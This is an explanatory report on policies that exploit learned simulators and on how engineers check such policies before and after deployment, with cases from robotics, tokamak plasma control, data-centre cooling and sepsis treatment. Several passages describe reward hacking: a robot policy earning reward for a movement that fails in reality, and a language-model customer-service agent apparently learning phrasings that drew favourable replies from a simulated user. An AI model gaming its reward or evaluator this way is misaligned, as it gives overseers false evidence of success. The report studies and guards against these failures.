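After the first round, the cube-pushing policy had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. The video model had never learned what happens when the policy does this, so the policy could earn reward in the model for a movement that doesn't work in reality. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is model exploitation as this report uses the term. They recorded real attempts by this policy, added them to the data and refitted the model. Policies trained in the refitted model pushed the cube more precisely.

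Each round of policy training restarted from the original policy, so the second policy didn't inherit the first one's bad habit. Restarting takes more computation, but it is a sensible precaution when the previous policy may have learned to exploit the old model.

The generated video became too blurry for reliable training after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left LIBERO's long tasks for later work. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits long tasks into stages. Each rollout starts from a recorded state at the beginning of a stage and gets a reward for completing that stage, so the model never has to generate the earlier stages. On a four-stage phone-packaging task, success rose from 30% to 75%.

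WoVR+ also predicts several camera views and the robot's joint positions, which current policies use as inputs. It changes how the policy explores, because jerky random actions made the video predictions worse. Across six real tasks, average success rose by 16.7 percentage points. WoVR+ refits the model in the same way as WoVR, on a mix of the improved policy's attempts and the original ones. This is close to what Ross and Bagnell recommended, except that the original attempts come from a weak policy and may not cover what a good one would do.

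### Scoring rollouts for hallucination

A different approach leaves the video model as it is and gives less reward to rollouts that look unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a second network to give every eight generated frames a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To create its training data, they fed recorded actions to the video model and compared the generated frames with the recorded ones, checking appearance, depth and motion. They also included a measure of image quality. During policy training the network needs only the generated frames, the actions and two context images, and the reward becomes

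R̂ = (1 − αH)R.

The setting α controls the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.9, a success earns 0.73 instead of 1.

This penalty has less effect than it appears to, because GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one attempt in a group earns any reward, cutting that reward to 0.73 shrinks the standard deviation by the same proportion, so the advantage stays the same. The penalty works only when the group contains other successes. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, the first with H = 0.1 and the second with H = 0.9. At α = 0.3 their advantages are about 1.9 and 1.3, so training still reinforces the dubious second attempt. At α = 1 they are about 2.5 and −0.1.

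Chen and colleagues compared HaWMPO with a version of WoVR that never refits its model. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO averaged 63.7% and WoVR without refitting averaged 60.9%. HaWMPO was 8 points better on the Spatial tasks but 2.4 points worse on the Goal tasks. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 increased its Goal score from 61.6% to 66.2%, above WoVR's 64.0%. The best value of α depends on the task, as with the pessimism settings for offline learning. On a real humanoid robot, average success over two tasks was 67.5% for the starting policy, 72.5% for WoVR and 80.0% for HaWMPO, with 20 trials per task.

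The scores agreed well with human judgement. People labelled 50 short generated clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. When a hallucinated clip was paired with a faithful one, the network scored the hallucinated clip higher about 94% of the time. Ranking the clips by poor image quality got the order right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp video is no sign that the physics is right.

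HaWMPO doesn't repair the model, so the policy continues to encounter false successes. The scoring network was also trained on recorded attempts, and it may become less reliable as the policy's behavior moves away from them. Chen and colleagues regard refitting as a separate improvement that could be added to their method.

### Repairing a model without new trials

The retraining loop needs examples of the model's failures, but some failures are too dangerous to repeat just to collect data. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving. They propose asking people which of two imagined steps is more physically plausible. A person doesn't need to know how to operate a robot to see that it shouldn't pass through a wall.

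People who compare rollouts have to be asked which is more plausible, not which is more successful. In a maze, an agent that passes through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so a person judging task performance might prefer that rollout and reinforce the error.

For a single step, the method turns the model's own probabilities into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = T̂(A) / (T̂(A) + T̂(B)).

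Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.3 to stopping at it. The formula then predicts that a person will choose stopping with a probability of one third. If the person chooses stopping, training raises the model's probability of stopping relative to passing through.

Each label carries little information, so RENEW mostly collects labels for states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. In 10×10 mazes, 1,600 labels chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from uniformly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 labels from uniformly chosen states made an existing model worse, while RENEW improved it. An untrained model needed about a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps.

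In these tests, a program that knew the true dynamics, rather than people, supplied every label without mistakes. Human judges would be less consistent. The main results measure the model's accuracy, so they don't show how much better or safer a policy would become. People may be good at spotting objects that vanish or pass through each other, but they are unlikely to notice that a simulated floor has slightly too much grip. RENEW will also collect few labels on errors that the whole ensemble shares.

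### Language models as simulated environments

Researchers now train software agents in a similar way. The agent might click on a web page or call a program, and a language model writes the response. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes DreamGym, which improved agents on a web-browsing benchmark without access to real websites during training. It also describes Simia-RL, where training in a simulated office environment gave better results than training in the real one, perhaps because the simulated feedback was more consistent. The survey also describes the risk of "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states the simulator never learned about and the simulator's responses stop resembling those of any real system.

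*EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how well language models simulate software one step at a time. It gives the model the current state and the rules that implement an action, then checks the result the model predicts. A good score doesn't show that the model can simulate software whose rules it hasn't seen, or keep track of the state over a long session.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, measured what appears to be exploitation of a simulated user. They trained customer-service agents that talked to a user played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The rest of the environment was a working database, and the reward depended on whether its final state was correct. One agent trained with the simulated user at a temperature of 0.1, which made the user's replies predictable, and another trained with it at 1.0.

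The agent trained with the predictable user learned faster and earned more reward in training. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with a different language model, GPT-4.1, simulating the user. On retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score with the original simulated user stayed high, so it had become worse only at dealing with an unfamiliar user. The agent trained at the higher temperature held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first.

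In the Doom experiment, too, a more random simulation gave lower training scores and better transfer. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the predictable user. But both test users were language models, so their experiment doesn't show how either agent would perform with people. Zeng and colleagues suggest training with several language models as users, and with users who interrupt or make mistakes.

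Another test found less evidence that a policy was exploiting its simulator. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a language model trained to write plans that a simulator scored under a set of rules. To test whether the model was exploiting the rules or only biases in the simulator's scoring, the researchers showed it 441 pairs of plans, each with one that had scored points and one that hadn't, and asked which would score higher. The model couldn't reliably pick the right one. This is some evidence against exploitation of the simulator, but a policy can learn by trial and error to produce plans that a simulator scores highly without being able to identify them when asked.

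## Checking the policy before and after deployment

A policy that looks safe in the model it was trained in must also pass tests that don't depend on that model. A sensible order is to compare the model's predictions with real results, test the policy in a separately built model, run staged trials on the real system, and keep monitoring the policy after deployment. Engineers have used some of these steps to test policies developed with learned models on fusion machines and data-centre cooling systems.

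### Comparing predicted and real results

The engineer runs the policy for some real episodes, then runs it in the model from the same starting states. Both sets of runs must cover the same number of steps and use the same discount factor. The engineer compares total reward and total safety cost, and repeats the comparison as training continues. Suppose a delivery robot gives these averages:

| Training round | Predicted return | Real return | Predicted cost | Real cost |
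|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 57 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 74 | 70 | 7 | 9 |
| 30 | 86 | 73 | 5 | 14 |
| 40 | 95 | 64 | 3 | 22 |

Both predicted figures improve throughout. The gap between predicted and real return grows from 3 to 31, the clearest sign that the policy is exploiting the model. A constant gap would be less worrying because it wouldn't change how the model ranks policies. The real cost starts rising after round 20, while the real return is still improving, so an engineer who tracked only return would keep the policy from round 30 and accept a higher cost.

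Comparing individual episodes also helps, because errors can cancel in the average. If the model overestimates the return by 30 in half the episodes and underestimates it by 30 in the other half, the average predicted and actual returns are equal. If the predicted return includes a value function's estimate of later rewards, the engineer should check that estimate separately, since it can be badly wrong even when the model is exact.

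In *Dream-MPC* (2026), Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that takes a few action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each to raise its predicted return. The gap was small on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task with a two-link pendulum. They suggest that short rollouts and replanning at every step helped.

This evidence comes from only one task and three training runs, with ten test episodes each. The planner also had little opportunity to find model errors that made a plan look better than it was, because it used only 75 model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for two older planners in the same tests. It averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the result is weak evidence about policies that perform well.

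On a harder task with a simulated running dog, Spieler and Behnke compared value estimates with average returns over 100 episodes. TD-MPC2's estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. A single check at the point where the estimates crossed the average returns would have shown no error.

### Testing in a second model

Running an untested policy on the real system may be too dangerous, so a second model can screen out some bad policies first. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, did this for a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They trained policies to control the plasma's rotation and temperature, using an ensemble of recurrent networks as the simulator. The ensemble had learned from about 16,000 past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in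 San Diego. They tested the policies on the same ensemble and on a separately built transformer model. The table shows returns on the rotation task, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| What the policy receives | Recurrent ensemble | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | −383 | −372 |
| Last ten steps | −375 | −469 |
| Its own memory of the shot | −362 | −441 |
| Current measurements and elapsed time | −316 | −418 |
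| Context from the learned plasma model | −299 | −345 |

The simplest policy ranked last in the ensemble but second in the transformer. Three designs that had seemed better than it in the ensemble did worse than it in the transformer. Only the policy that used context from the plasma model beat it in both.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the shortcut example, a recurrent network and a transformer fitted to the same five clean crossings would both predict no falls, because changing the type of network doesn't add the missing data. The second model needs a different source of information, such as separate measurements or physical equations, and even then the two may share a wrong assumption about friction.

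The test should also give the policy the kind of inputs it will receive after deployment. Sonker and colleagues trained their plasma model on smooth signals reconstructed after each shot, but a live controller receives noisier ones. When they simulated the live signals in the recurrent ensemble, the best policy's return on the rotation task fell from −299 to −1,032. A policy trained on simulated live signals had a return of −405.

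*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) fits a model to recordings from a simulator, trains a robot policy in that model, and scores the policy in the simulator. The score shows how much the learned model's errors hurt the policy, but not the effect of the simulator's own errors, so the benchmark evaluates physical robots separately.

For planners, the engineer can repeat the earlier test of ranking alternative actions, with an independent simulator or testbed as the reference. The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends also measuring how much value the planner loses by following the learned model's choice, and counting the unsafe plans the model predicts to be safe. The survey presents these measures as a proposal, not an established standard. It adds that even a perfect ranking does not help if the planner never generates a safe plan, so the engineer should also check how often a known safe option appears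 among the candidates.

### Ranking robot policies in video models

Some researchers now use video models to evaluate robot policies as well as to train them. In *WorldGym* (2025), a policy acts inside a generated video and a vision-language model judges whether it completed the task. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that researchers validate these systems by checking whether they rank policies in the same order as real trials do. A policy trained in a learned model is likely to visit new states and to exploit flaws in the video model. The survey warns that either behavior may cause a system tuned on familiar policies to misrank the policy.

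*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated the WorldGym test with five video models and three robot policies on 17 tasks. Each policy made 510 attempts in each model, and the researchers correlated the resulting success rates with real ones. But three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess gets the order right one time in six. Pooling all 51 combinations of policy and task gives more data points, but a model could produce a high correlation just by reflecting which tasks are hard.

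The judge in that test saw only the first, middle and last frames of each 40-frame attempt. Those frames may be enough to show whether a cup ended up on a plate, but a robot could bump someone's hand between them without affecting its score.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) made a much larger comparison, with seven video models, eight manipulation tasks and more than 324,000 simulated attempts. Its own model scored 14.9% better than strong alternatives on the main measure of agreement with real execution, but this relative gain doesn't show how often the model picks the wrong policy. The two world models discussed earlier overestimated weak policies most, which is a reason to use these systems to decide which policies to try first and to base the release decision on real trials.

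### How many real trials are enough

The 95% upper bound used earlier for the shortcut's risk of a fall applies to any series of trials without a failure. After n such trials, the bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. Many of the real-robot results in the previous section came from 30 or fewer trials per task. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the engineer needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a 1% limit.

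These figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred trips on a dry floor provide almost no evidence about how the policy will perform on a wet one. The figures also apply only to the policy that was tested, because retraining produces a new policy with its own failure rate.

Choosing among policies by their trial results brings back the optimizer's curse. If 20 policies each fail 10% of the time and each gets 30 trials, there is a 58% chance that at least one completes all its trials without failing. The engineer should run new trials on the chosen policy and use only those to estimate its failure rate.

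Trials are more informative if the engineer records how close each one came to failure. A robot that stops 2 centimetres from a wall has passed, but such a narrow margin is a reason for concern. Automation can reduce the work of running trials. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained policies in a video model and tested them on AutoEval, a service with two real robot arms where a separate policy resets the scene after each attempt.

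Engineers should test a new policy on an expensive system in stages. In shadow mode, the policy selects actions, but the existing controller still controls the system. Engineers can spot strange choices without risk, but they can't see what would have happened if the system had carried them out. The policy can then take control under restricted conditions, such as low speed, and engineers relax the restrictions only if the policy meets targets set beforehand.

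### A staged trial on a tokamak

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) describe such a process in detail in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*. TCV is a tokamak in Lausanne, and the task was to shut down a high-performance plasma without a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the machine. Their model combined physical equations with neural networks. They trained it on 311 past shutdowns, with only five incomplete examples from high-performance plasmas.

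Researchers used reinforcement learning in a learned plasma model to design each shutdown in advance, with limits on several quantities linked to instability. People then entered the planned settings into the control system, so the policy never controlled the machine live. The researchers aimed to lower the plasma current to 40 kiloamps. With the old settings, the plasma had disrupted at about 80 kiloamps.

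The first optimised shot reached the target before disrupting, but the plasma didn't follow the planned shape. The team traced this to an old software fault and spent two shots fixing it. The next shot disrupted because small errors in the plasma's position made the plasma much less stable. The training had not allowed for this effect, so the team added random position errors to the training environment. Later shots had similar errors without the same loss of stability.

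On the final day, the team recorded the model's predictions before each shot, so they couldn't adjust the model to fit the result. Two shots repeated the earlier conditions, and two started at a 20% higher current, for which TCV had no shutdown data. All four ended below the target current.

After four successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 53%. Across the experiment, the energy left in the plasma at the end was significantly lower than in earlier shots. The improvement in current was significant only without the two shots used to fix the software. Wang, Pau and colleagues urge caution because the samples were small and a tokamak's behaviour drifts over time. The trials were most useful for exposing faults, one in the control software and one in the training assumptions.

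### Monitoring after release

No realistic number of trials can cover every situation a policy will encounter, so after release the operator should keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes and track the real safety cost, near misses and how often the fallback takes over. Waiting for accidents is too slow because, even if the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 trips to one in 1,000, the first failure will take 1,000 trips to appear, on average.

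A large prediction error shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a worn tyre, a faulty sensor or a late command. The next action may be unsafe even when the error is small. Disagreement among value functions can give another warning. In Spieler and Behnke's tests on the running dog, episodes with higher disagreement usually had lower returns. The rank correlation between disagreement and return was −0.93 when the policy acted alone and −0.80 when their planner adjusted its actions.

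An alarm threshold that is too low causes frequent false alarms. At ten steps per second, an alarm that goes off wrongly on 1% of steps produces 360 false alarms an hour, and people will soon ignore it. But a threshold that is too high may delay the alarm until the fallback can no longer help. The operator should measure the time from the start of a problem to the alarm, and from the alarm to the moment the fallback has control. The total must be shorter than the time available to prevent harm once the problem starts.

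The rules for handing control to a fallback should be in place before release. A delivery robot could slow down when its prediction errors grow, and hand over to its fallback while it still has room to stop. The operator should withdraw the policy from service if safety violations in operation exceed the allowed limit, the fallback fails, or the same unexplained alarm keeps recurring. The system must also have a safe way to stop. A tokamak's operators can't just switch off a high-performance plasma, so the TCV team had to design a shutdown procedure.

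Records from these interventions can corrupt the next model. Suppose the policy proposes driving on, the fallback controller brakes instead, and the robot stops safely. If the log pairs the safe stop with the proposed action, the retrained model will learn that driving on is safe. In their survey, Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the proposed action from the one carried out.

An updated model or policy needs its own checks, because an update can break something that used to work. The survey recommends testing the update on a fixed set of old scenarios and any newly discovered hazards, then running it in shadow mode. If the update causes problems, the operator should restore the whole previous system, including the alarm thresholds and fallback, because the old policy may not work with the new settings.

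### Fusion plasma control

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave a policy live control of part of the DIII-D tokamak. The policy had to keep the plasma pressure high while avoiding tearing instability, a break in the magnetic structure that often leads to a disruption. A learned model predicted the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The policy earned a reward equal to the pressure if the likelihood of tearing was below a threshold, and a penalty otherwise. Training started from recorded plasma states and looked only one prediction ahead, so errors could not build up over a long rollout.

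The policy could change only the total heating power and one feature of the plasma's shape, both within set ranges. The tokamak's existing control system turned the policy's commands into coil currents and beam settings and enforced other limits. The team also checked that the experiments fell within the range of the training data.

With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the main phase. The most cautious policy, with a threshold of 0.2, failed. The model could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, which was early enough to act, but when the policy tried to cut the heating power, the power was already at a preset minimum. Operators had set this safety limit to avoid a different problem, and its absence from the training environment contributed to the failure.

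One more shot disrupted after an unrelated loss of current control. Before the policy took over, all but one of the session's shots had disrupted, so the result is encouraging, but the session was short. The reported tearing likelihoods are weaker evidence than the disruption record because they came from the same model used to train the policy.

Two later experiments at DIII-D were also small. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) used a learned model to choose settings in advance, and avoided tearing in four of eight runs under conditions where tearing had historically occurred 77% of the time. If the method had made no difference, the chance of four or more runs without tearing would still have been about 9%.

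Sonker and colleagues tested their chosen policy in two live shots. Its average tracking error was about 20% of the target for rotation and 52% for temperature. In the rotation shot, the controller overcorrected in response to a spike that was probably a measurement error. The team describes the shots as demonstrations and notes that training didn't include sensor or actuator failures, which are common on the real machine.

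### Data-centre cooling

Cooling is an easier setting for a learned policy because temperatures change over minutes, which gives operators time to intervene. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes an early system that learned a linear model from limited, safe exploration and used it to plan fan speeds and water flow in a large commercial data centre. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) trained a policy offline in learned models because trial and error on the real equipment could have overheated the servers. The policy then controlled a test facility.

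*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin, a simulation of a particular building that is kept up to date with sensor data. The twin combines physical equations with learned components. Several policies train in the twin, which also tests their proposed behaviour before use, and an expert reviews the result. On a real cooling system, this approach used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control and broke none of the operator's service commitments.

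The physical equations may reduce the twin's errors outside its data, but testing a policy in the twin it trained in isn't an independent check. If the twin underestimates how fast a room heats up, a policy that would overheat the real room can still pass. The expert and the live temperature readings are the independent checks. The "up to" before 4.09% means that this was the best result, not the average. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that studies of predictive models in this field rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it actually saves.

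### Treatment recommendations for sepsis

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted intensive-care records into 750 patient states, estimated how treatments moved patients between those states, and computed the best policy in the resulting model. They tested the policy only on past records.

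Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to those the policy recommended. This doesn't show that the doses saved lives, because doctors may have given them to patients who were already more likely to recover. Past records are also of little use for evaluating a policy that differs from usual practice. If doctors have a 30% chance of choosing the policy's dose at each of ten decisions, only about six in a million records will match the policy at all ten.

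### The record of actual harm

There is no reliable estimate of how often errors in learned models cause accidents. Wang and colleagues, whose survey draws on 163 works, write that the studies they discuss on gaps in training data don't establish how often accidents happen in operation. They call their own accounts of how a model error leads to harm "causal possibilities, not accident reconstructions". Few of these policies have run outside simulators and laboratories, so the lack of recorded accidents doesn't show that the rate is low.

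The tokamak disruptions are the clearest failures on machines where failure can have serious consequences. They happened in research machines, where disruptions are a known risk, and the experimenters reported no injuries. Seo, Kim and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite an October 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco as an example of serious harm from incorrect dynamics. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

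Cruise gave a more specific cause in its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed still. The manoeuvre was meant to make the car safe but caused further injury. Neither Cruise, in its notice, nor Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that the driving policy was trained in a learned model, so the accident isn't evidence of model exploitation. To establish model exploitation in a future case, investigators would need records of what the system observed, what it predicted for each option, and which action it carried out.
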